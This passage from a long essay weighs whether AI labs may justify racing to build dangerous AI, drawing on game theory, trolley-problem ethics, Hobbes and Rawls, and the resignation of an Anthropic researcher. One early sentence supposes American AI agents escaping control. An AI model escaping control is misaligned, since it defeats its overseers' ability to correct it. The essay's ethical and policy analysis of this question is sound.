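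Showing rivals what went wrong may therefore do more good than reassuring them. Sinha complains that Amodei's essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If Chinese officials underestimate the danger, an honest account of how American AI agents escaped control could slow them down more than a promise that American labs will behave. For the same reason, a lab that plays down its accidents makes its rivals more likely to race.

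### More than two players

Roussel and colleagues defend using two players by arguing that very few states have the necessary computing power and talent. That is reasonable for the United States and China, but less so for the labs. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a lab should pause if its only rival is 80% likely to pause. If there is a second rival that is also 80% likely to pause and decides independently, the chance that both pause is only 64%. If the payoffs stay the same and one racer is enough to spoil the pause, the lab should now race, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

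Labs also compete within countries that are competing with each other. American labs operate under a government that could penalize them all, while no authority stands above the United States and China. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma at home, Congress could end it, even if the two countries had only trust to rely on. But politicians are also competing for office, and they may care more about an election in two years than a catastrophe in ten years.

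Most of these models also let players choose only between racing and pausing, so they can't be used to test whether pacing (slower, safer development) would be stable. Roussel and colleagues suspect that pacing might be the best choice in a narrow range of cases. The same models assume that the race stops when somebody wins, but a careless loser could still finish later.

Judging a race by its early rewards can also be misleading. In the repeated game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns more in every round by working unsafely, whatever its competitor does, but unsafe work also raises its risk of a later setback. Real companies get revenue from each new model long before anyone knows whether the project was a mistake.

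The payoffs also cover only the players. Tan compares the players' choices with those of a benevolent planner who counts the harm to both, and finds that even players who weigh their own full losses deploy too early. But the planner leaves out everyone else, and a real catastrophe would also kill people who are not players.

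## Risking other people's lives without their consent

An AI catastrophe would mostly kill people who have no part in the race and never agreed to it. According to Premise 3, a lab may put these people at risk if doing so lowers the total risk they face.

Even if a careful lab lowers the total risk, it is still building something that might kill everyone, and if that happens, the lab will have done it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that private companies should never be able to endanger everyone alive in this way, but he still took a job at Anthropic in November 2025.

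### The lesser evil

In 1967, the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the standard case for thinking about this. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In a later version, a bystander can do the same by pulling a switch. Most people think the bystander may pull it. Far fewer think he may push a heavy man off a footbridge so that the man's body stops the trolley, though this would also kill one and save five. A common explanation is that pushing the man uses him to stop the trolley, whereas pulling the switch would save the five even if nobody were on the other track.

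This distinction helps the labs, because nobody's death is part of their plan. But an unintended killing can count as the lesser evil only if the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done (proportion), no less harmful way of preventing it is available (necessity), and the act has a real prospect of success. The duty to seek coordination comes from the necessity condition, because coordination may be a less harmful way of preventing the same harm.

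Premise 3 doesn't consider how much risk the lab imposes relative to how much it removes. In an earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe was 20% if the lab abstained and 15% if it built. Suppose the lab's own AI accounts for 5 of those 15 percentage points and its rivals' AI for the other 10. The lab then imposes 5 points of risk and removes 10. But if the lab nearly always wins the race, its own AI might account for 14 points and its rivals' for only 1, so it imposes 14 points to remove 19. The total is 15% in both cases, but in the second the lab is like a bystander who kills 14 people to save 19. Many people who would kill one to save five would hesitate to do that.

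It is also harder for a lab to show that its action will save lives than it is for the bystander, who can see where the rails go. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60% chance that taking part lowers the risk of everyone dying by five percentage points, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by five. The expected gain is one percentage point, or 80 million lives. That is an enormous benefit if the estimate is right, but the lab would be risking everyone's life on a judgment only slightly better than a coin toss, made by people who profit from taking part.

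Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University who works on the ethics of killing, argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that a bystander who is permitted to turn the trolley is usually required to, because people have a duty to prevent great harm when they can do so permissibly and with little sacrifice. If a lab's case is like the trolley, the lab has a duty to build AI, not just permission, and it can hardly object that the sacrifice is too great when the work is so profitable. Anyone who thinks a lab could close without wronging humanity has to reject Frowe's argument or doubt that the lab is much like the bystander.

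Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, eventually decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she reasoned that he would be free to refuse to turn it onto himself if he could, and that he can't force on someone else a sacrifice he wouldn't make. The people who run AI labs can partly answer this, since a catastrophe would kill them too. But they chose the gamble, and they will be much richer than everyone else if it succeeds.

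### The murder analogy

In an online debate about Anthropic, one critic compared building dangerous AI to murder. The critic said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself, even in a way that is slightly less likely to work. The critic argued that moral rules still apply when other people break them, and that people need those rules most when they have a clever reason for making an exception.

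A defender of the company replied that if you don't murder someone, that person normally lives, whereas if a lab doesn't build AI, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway. The defender thought a lab was more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness.

The difference this reply points to is real, and it also separates the labs from the bystander. The man on the side track was safe until the bystander pulled the switch. But a lab that lowers everyone's risk from 20% to 15% gives each person a better chance of surviving, including those its own AI might kill. If those were the only two options, even a selfish person would choose 15%. The lab could then argue that proportion matters less than it does in the trolley case, because it endangers the same people it helps.

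But as the critic pointed out, surgeons normally need permission, however good the odds are. They may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because nobody can ask him, but once he wakes up and tells them what he wants, they can no longer rely on their own guess. The public can be asked, though asking eight billion people is difficult, and a lab that hasn't seriously tried to get an answer can't claim the exception for emergencies.

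The defender also mentioned nuclear weapons. A country that keeps them adds to the risk of nuclear winter, yet few people think it must disarm while its rivals stay armed. This is a closer comparison than surgery because the danger comes from rivals who make their own choices. But a nuclear arsenal can deter a rival from using its weapons, while a new AI model mostly gives other labs a reason to hurry.

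### A driver in a crowd

Suppose a road runs through a crowd, and the first driver to reach the far end wins a prize. A reckless driver, who has a 20% chance of killing someone, is about to set off. A more careful driver speeds into the crowd to get there first. He says that he has only a 10% chance of killing someone, and that a worse driver would have driven through if he had stayed home.

If his car somehow keeps the other one off the road, he has cut the danger from 20% to 10%. But if both of them drive, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one kills someone is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. His safer driving helps the crowd only if he also keeps the other driver off the road or makes him drive more safely. New AI labs have mostly operated alongside their rivals instead of replacing them.

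Even if he keeps the other driver out, the crowd might ask why he didn't park across the entrance instead. If he hit a child, her parents would hardly accept the excuse that a worse driver would probably have hit somebody.

The other driver may have the same excuse. Perhaps he thinks he is the careful one. Each then treats the other's driving as something he can't change and uses it to justify his own. Both cars endanger the crowd, though each driver thinks he is protecting it.

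Someone else's wrongdoing can sometimes justify a harmful act. If a villain sends a trolley toward five people, a bystander may still be justified in turning it toward one. A lab in a race is in a different position from the bystander, because it is part of the reason the other labs give for racing, whereas the villain didn't start the trolley out of fear of what the bystander might do.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The lab may make everyone safer than they would be if only others built dangerous AI, but it puts them at risk compared with a world where no one builds it. The first comparison shows whether the lab's presence helps. It doesn't show whether people have a complaint against the lab, because that also depends on what they are entitled to. If a gang takes $100 a week from every shopkeeper in a town and keeps out another gang that would take $200, the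 shopkeepers are better off with the first gang, but it still has no right to their money.

On a stricter view, each lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow, which would probably mean stopping. Carlsmith replies that some competitors intend to keep building whatever anyone else does, so one lab's restraint can't be part of a common policy with them. He is right about those competitors, but his reply doesn't cover labs whose leaders say they would slow down if the others did.

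### What could make the risk legitimate

Nobody can get consent from all eight billion people, and a rule that required everyone's consent to every risk would also forbid driving. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed a more practical test in 2003: we may expose a person to a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians benefit from roads, and drivers need licences and must obey speed limits that voters can change.

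Frontier AI poses much larger risks under much weaker rules. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is a hundred times the limit suggested by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which is that an industry should not normally impose an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 on members of the public. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and covers the whole AI industry, but one lab's share of the risk would have to be tiny to meet that standard.

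In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith suggests that a government could require such companies to make a case for safety at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight. The government could also make it illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party certified that they had met clear standards. He says this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

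An elected legislature would have much better authority to accept the risk of building dangerous AI than a company's board does. But only about 4% of humanity lives in the United States, and Congress can't consent for people in Kenya or Japan. A treaty would cover more of them, though many governments don't represent their own people well. Whichever body decides would also need to see the evidence and be able to refuse, which it can't do if the lab would train its next model regardless of the answer.

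Compensation could also matter, because people sometimes owe something for harm they were justified in causing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who escapes a blizzard by breaking into a stranger's cabin and burning the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he should pay for the furniture. After human extinction there would be nobody to pay, so an AI lab would have to pay in advance.

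An AI lab could not afford to compensate everyone for the risk it imposes on them. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Divided among eight billion people, that is about $160 each, which would cover even a one-percentage-point risk of death only if a life were worth no more than $16,000. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million. A lab that makes people safer overall could say that it owes them nothing, but that depends on accepting its view of the risk they would face without it.

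Medical cures and cheaper goods might be worth far more to people than a share of the company, and a lab required to share them widely would have a better case than one that merely hoped to. But people would value the same gamble differently. A dying man might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, while his granddaughter would probably prefer to wait. Carlsmith doubts that the benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, even for an entirely selfish person, who would probably do better if everyone waited a few years for safety research. He thinks the only viable justifications are based on what others will build.

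### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, thought a person could be right to do something and still be morally guilty for doing it. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagined a politician whose police have captured a rebel leader. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings across the city. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

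Walzer thought that the order might be right but that the politician should still consider himself guilty. A leader who felt no guilt would give such orders too easily. Walzer also wanted the politician to suffer some penalty, though he admitted that there is usually nobody to impose one.

Anthropic comes close to admitting dirty hands in *Claude's Constitution*. It writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. This is better than pretending the situation is fine, but the company gives up very little by saying so. Unlike Anthropic, Walzer's politician also holds a public office, and voters can remove him from it.

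The idea of "dirty hands", that an act can be justified overall and still wrong someone, applies only when the act was justified. If a lab could have prevented the danger in a safer way, it acted wrongly, however bad its founders feel about it. A lab would also have to answer for its actions before any catastrophe, for example by publishing its own estimate of the risk it imposes, letting outsiders stop it, and giving up some of the profits.

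### Leaving and joining

Most people who build AI work for companies they didn't found. Like Williams's chemist George, they have to decide whether to take part in a project that will continue without them.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

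Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think no company could build AI of this kind responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected pressure to race would force companies to cut corners, and he thought "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

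He also answered the race justification in his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves. He considered this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He argued that rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better path is available. This puts the burden of proof on the lab, which seems right when other people's lives are at stake.

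Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger. He stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best, although he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone.

Ten months before Coxon left, Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He agrees with Coxon about most of the facts. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, thinks no company has an adequate plan, and believes that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face the fact that it might cause human extinction.

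Carlsmith gives two reasons for joining anyway. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study frontier models, share evidence of danger and push for good rules, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks that working there could be right even if the company does more harm than good. An employee usually strengthens what the organization does, so joining a harmful organization usually does harm. But a particular job can be an exception, and he thinks Hubinger's is one.

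Carlsmith grants that a job that does good might still be wrong to take. On this question he relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are acting rightly. That intuition is rather weak support, since people find it hard to believe that colleagues they admire are doing wrong. One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he work for an international treaty instead. But Carlsmith doesn't claim to be certain he chose the best job, and somebody has to do the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to allow time for.

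The two men's choices conflict less than they seem to, because their jobs were different. Coxon made models more capable. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague says he was "building the brain", and a friend recalls trying to talk him out of pretraining because it might be dangerous. Coxon could have moved to safety research without leaving the company. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he told a Stanford audience in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

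Coxon may be underrating what he achieved by leaving. Within days, the heads of rival labs were calling for a slowdown, and Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. They may have been about to speak up anyway, but Coxon would hardly have drawn that much attention if he had stayed on as one more safety researcher. In *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, Grayson (2026) reports that Coxon also told the Stanford audience that labs claim to support slowing down, without meaning it, to prevent a "mass exodus" of employees. If Coxon is right, employees have considerable collective power, and those who stay could use it by telling the company what would make them leave.

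Money makes it harder for employees of AI companies to judge their company's work. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, but he kept his shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money". After people ridiculed him for this, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organizations. Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or deploying a model. The reader has a point, since refusing the shares would have removed at least that conflict of interest.

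Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. If the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants, he would also consider that a strong reason to leave.

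## Where the duty to seek coordination comes from, and what it demands

Amodei has already accepted that AI companies have a duty to try to slow down together. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that he wrote that the plan in his September essay wouldn't be easy to carry out, but that there is a duty to humanity to try. How hard a company has to try, and what it has to give up, depends on where that duty comes from. At least four arguments support it, and they differ in whom they bind and what they require.

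### The plea of necessity

A lab that relies on premise 4 claims that no safer alternative is available. It can't know that without looking for one, and the more people it puts at risk, the harder it has to look. A fire crew can glance around for a hydrant before pulling down an empty shed, but it should search the whole street before pulling down a house with people asleep inside.

The lab can't bring about a joint slowdown alone, but one of its alternatives is to seek an agreement while it builds. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe was 15% if the lab built and 5% if all the leading labs slowed down together. If a serious effort has a one in ten chance of producing an agreement, building while making that effort carries a risk of 14% (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5%). Building without seeking an agreement carries a risk of 15%, so it isn't the least harmful option,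 and the lab can't plead necessity for it. If others are seeking an agreement and the lab's lobbying cuts their chance of success from 10% to 5%, the lobbying raises the risk by half a percentage point.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that much more could be at stake. In its calibrated model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If every lab gives a 25% share to safety but keeps racing, the risk falls only to about 54%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. But the common rule accounts only for the labs' own interests, not losses to everyone else, so even a selfish industry should want it.

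Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation that made the act necessary. The International Court of Justice had already applied this rule in 1997, when Hungary pleaded ecological necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The court found that Hungary had helped bring the situation about.

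A lab contributes to the race just by taking part in it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which companies mistreat software copies of human brains to keep up with competitors and so add to the competition they fear. If contributing to the race always disqualified a lab from using the race as a justification, no lab could use it, including one that joined late and made little difference. It seems fairer to ask whether a lab has made an agreement less likely, for example by fighting laws that would have bound its rivals too.

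This is the strongest of the four arguments against a lab that uses the race justification, because it relies only on a condition of the lab's own defense. It does not apply to a lab that never pleads necessity.

### Peace first

Thomas Hobbes argued for a similar duty in *Leviathan* (1651) without assuming that anyone cares about strangers. He imagined people living without a government, where each has a reason to strike first because each fears attack. The resulting war leaves everyone worse off. In chapter 14, Hobbes derived his first law of nature from their interest in staying alive. Everyone ought to "endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and only those who can't obtain it may use the means of war. His second law adds that people should be willing to give up their unlimited freedom if others will too, keeping only as much as they would allow everyone else.

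A lab following these laws would offer to slow down on equal terms before it raced, though it wouldn't have to slow down first. Hobbes thought that someone who keeps his side of a bargain first, when nobody can compel the other side, "does but betray himself to his enemy". But he also thought that people can break an agreement out of fear only if something has happened since they made it to make them afraid. A lab that had promised to slow down couldn't back out by saying that it had never trusted its rivals.

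Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, asks for more than Hobbes did. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says he thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Like Hobbes, he allows racing only after attempts at peace have failed, but he also accepts the risk of pausing first. A country with a lead can bear that risk more easily than Hobbes's people, any of whom could kill any other.

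Hobbes's argument fits countries better than companies. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. American labs have a government over them, so they can't claim the freedom he gave to people without one. He also let people without a government judge for themselves whether there was any hope of peace, which would let a lab that doesn't want to coordinate decide there is none. If peace fails, his law permits every advantage of war, however dangerous to bystanders. His argument therefore supports seeking an agreement but gives almost no guidance on how to build AI without one. By contrast, churches that accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament expected governments to keep working for peace while they stayed armed.

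### A group that can act

In 1970, the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for doing nothing. In one of her cases, three strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies. Held thought we could blame them for failing to organize themselves to choose a method, though not for failing to use any particular one, since none was obviously right. By Held's reasoning, the labs' disagreement about whether to pause, pace or carry on doesn't excuse them from finding a way to decide.

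Stephanie Collins argued in 2013 that a group with no means of making decisions can't have duties. Instead, she argued, each member has a duty to take steps toward forming a group that can act, responding to the steps the others take. On her account, no lab can blame "the industry", because each must do its share of the organizing.

Some lab employees reason in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. People who invoke the race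 to justify building dangerous AI usually make Gao's first point but leave out the need to coordinate.

Collins's duty applies only if the steps have a reasonable chance of working and aren't too burdensome. The leading labs are in a good position to take them, since they are few and rich and their leaders have known each other for years. But comparing the labs to rescuers is somewhat too generous, because they are helping to create the danger, whereas Held's strangers didn't cause the building to collapse. So besides the duty to organize, the labs have the ordinary duty not to make things worse.

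### Helping to build just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions where they exist and to help establish them where they don't, at least when this can be done "without too much cost to ourselves". This duty doesn't depend on what people have promised, so it also covers labs that never use the race justification, as well as their investors and employees.

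This is the least demanding of the four arguments because it limits how much anyone must sacrifice. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could hardly claim that paying for outside evaluators or backing a law is too great a sacrifice. But it might claim that about losing first place, and Rawls didn't specify how much sacrifice is too much.

Rawls insisted that the arrangements be just. If two American labs agreed to slow down and keep everyone else behind them, they might lower the risk, but people elsewhere would have good reason to object. Rawls's duty supports public rules that bind every lab equally better than it supports such a deal.

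### What a lab would have to do

These arguments lead to eight requirements, and outsiders could check each of them at least partly.

| Requirement | What outsiders could look for | Arguments that support it |
|---|---|---|
| State publicly when the justification would fail | A list of events or test results that would end it | Necessity |
| Promise to slow down if others do | Named rivals, thresholds and acceptable evidence | All four |
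| Support verification and binding rules | Evaluators' access, and the bills the lab backs | All four |
| Not lobby against such rules or inflate the rivalry | Lobbying records, and consistent estimates of rivals' progress | All four |
| Share evidence of danger | Prompt reports of incidents and worrying results | Necessity, Held and Collins |
| Spend any lead on safety | Delays, and staff moved to safety work | Necessity |
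| Accept real costs | Lost revenue or a smaller lead | Necessity; Collins and Rawls up to a limit |
| Stop when the premises fail | Whether the lab stops when an event on its list happens | Necessity |

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise doesn't specify what result would change the company's mind, so outsiders couldn't tell when Anthropic was obliged to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to answer a more definite question, which he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander, about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, he would have good reason to try to bring his rivals into such a pause.

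A conditional commitment can be so broad that the lab making it never has to give anything up. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Lawfare reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. That is probably true of a full pause, but it means that a single lab's refusal would release everyone else from the commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept". A lab could add smaller offers that are easier to trigger, such as a promise to match any delay of up to two months by its closest rival, whatever happens in other countries.

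A lab's support for binding rules is easiest to check when the lab names the powers it wants governments to have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Anyone can compare these requests with the bills Anthropic later supports or drafts.

Exaggerating the rivalry is harder to spot, because a lab can do it without saying anything false. Estimates of how far China lags in AI vary widely, and a lab might quote the smallest gap to legislators and the largest to investors. It should publish a single estimate, with its reasons, and use it with both audiences. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, so a careless estimate can do harm.

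AI developers can share evidence of danger without publishing how they build their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Anthropic's model made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, a newer model was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Publishing these results lets governments see how quickly AI is becoming useful for AI research without showing rivals how to catch up, though it might also make rivals hurry.

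### Leaving it to governments

Many people think coordination is a government's job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Competition law also discourages companies from coordinating on their own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that they may hold back for fear of antitrust action.

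The best reply is that a company can help bring about rules without making them itself. Amodei argues that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in May 2023 that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and that companies could voluntarily start following rules that an international agency might one day impose.

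Governments may also refuse to act. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns. A lab that leaves coordination to a government that dismisses such concerns can expect to keep racing.

But voluntary standards let the companies decide who takes part and what counts as safe, and companies can use them to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" but would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Karpf's worry applies to that plan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei now says only a law can ensure wide compliance. If Congress passes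 no law and grants no antitrust exemption, a lab might do everything it reasonably can to reach an agreement and still fail. It would have met its duty to seek one, but the world would be hardly any safer.

### Cheap effort

A company gives up almost nothing by calling for an agreement, and nobody can measure how sincerely it wants one. A duty to seek an agreement might therefore only lead companies to make more convincing public statements.

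One answer is to judge a lab by what it gives up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In response, Amodei listed choices that had lost the company money or part of its lead, including withholding Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, setting biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

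A costly measure counts toward the duty to seek coordination only if it makes coordination more likely or gives people more time. Accepting real costs shows that a company cares about something besides profit, but not that it is seeking an agreement. Strict biological safeguards, for example, protect people from misuse but do nothing to get rivals to negotiate. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies may even make an agreement with China harder to reach, though Amodei argues that export controls let democracies negotiate from strength.

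The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much time it gains. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. To judge a delay's effect, outsiders would need to know which research had stopped, and they can find out only if the lab lets someone in to look.

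### Losing influence

Amodei's main worry about falling behind is that a lab would lose its influence over rivals. He told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. Calvin also reports that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord on AI.

But influence won't slow the race if a lab keeps its whole lead so that rivals will listen, then never asks them to do anything that would make it lose that lead. A lab also gives up very little by making a conditional offer until rivals accept it, and then the rivals have to give something up too. And since Amodei concedes that a lab can have some influence without leading, second place is evidently not as hopeless as the comment implied.

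This reply works less well for unconditional costs, because a lab can use up its lead only once. In the example above, suppose a failed effort weakens the careful lab and so raises the risk above 15%. With a one in ten chance of success, the effort is worth making if failure adds less than about 1.1 percentage points. With a one in a hundred chance, the limit is only about 0.1 points. A lab may therefore be right to save its lead for a moment when rivals are more willing or when the extra time would do more good. It should then say in advance what it is waiting for, because others cannot otherwise tell whether it is saving its lead or trying to win.

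### Labs that don't want to slow down

Some people doubt that slowing down would help at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they oppose racing, describe one reason for this doubt. If alignment research depends mostly on progress at the frontier, slowing AI down would slow safety work too. A lab that believes this may think it has no duty to seek a coordinated slowdown, because the slowdown would be harmful.

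The lab is right about that, because none of the four arguments requires anyone to work toward an agreement that would make things worse. But it can't use the race justification either, because its rivals aren't its reason for building.

People with doubts about a slowdown can still support making one possible. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, The Decoder reports. He still signed "Pacing the Frontier" because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis. His reason won't persuade someone who expects governments to misuse any power they get to slow AI development. But few lab leaders reject every kind of slowdown. Amodei opposes a pause but wants pacing, so he owes a serious effort to achieve pacing.

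### The lab in front

A lab in third place can say that slowing down alone would change nothing, because the labs ahead of it would still arrive first, but the leader can't say this. Suppose three labs would reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 18 months. If the second or third lab slows down alone, the capability still arrives in month 12. If the leader slows down by two months, it arrives in month 14, without any rival overtaking the leader. Any further delay requires the second lab to slow down too, and together they could delay the capability until month 18. These dates assume that the followers keep their pace, but they might speed up if they saw a chance to win, or slow down because they had less to copy.

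The leader therefore has a heavier duty than its rivals. It can give the world some extra time without anyone's agreement, so it can't claim that its rivals leave it no choice about that part of the delay. It also has the most to offer in a negotiation. In September 2026, Karpf thought the leader was Anthropic. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier. If he is right, an agreement between them might gain more time than either could alone.

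Leaders also have a temptation that followers don't, to seek a slowdown for their own advantage, because one that holds everyone in place keeps the leader in front. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation is self-serving, but a leader could answer it by offering terms that are stricter for itself than for the others. It might slow down first, or accept a limit on its own models that lets the others get closer without passing it.

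Followers also have a duty to promise not to use the leader's restraint to overtake it. Without that promise, the leader has a good reason to stop slowing down once its lead is gone. Making the promise means giving up a follower's best chance of winning, but a follower that says it races only because the leader does should be willing to make it.

All this assumes that the labs know who is in front, which is hard to tell when the best models are private. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI decided to publish changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though the figures were commercially sensitive. If the other labs did the same, each would have a better idea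 of how much time it could give up before a rival passed it.

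## Earlier cases from nuclear and biological weapons

Governments and scientists built nuclear and biological weapons because they feared an enemy would have them first. Historians know much more about how those decisions turned out than anyone can yet know about the decisions of AI companies.

### The German bomb

In December 1938, scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein helped revise the letter and signed it on August 2, 1939. The Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939* notes that the letter pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying the metal. Roosevelt set up a committee and gave it $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The United States began its full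 industrial effort, the Manhattan Project, only on December 6, 1941.

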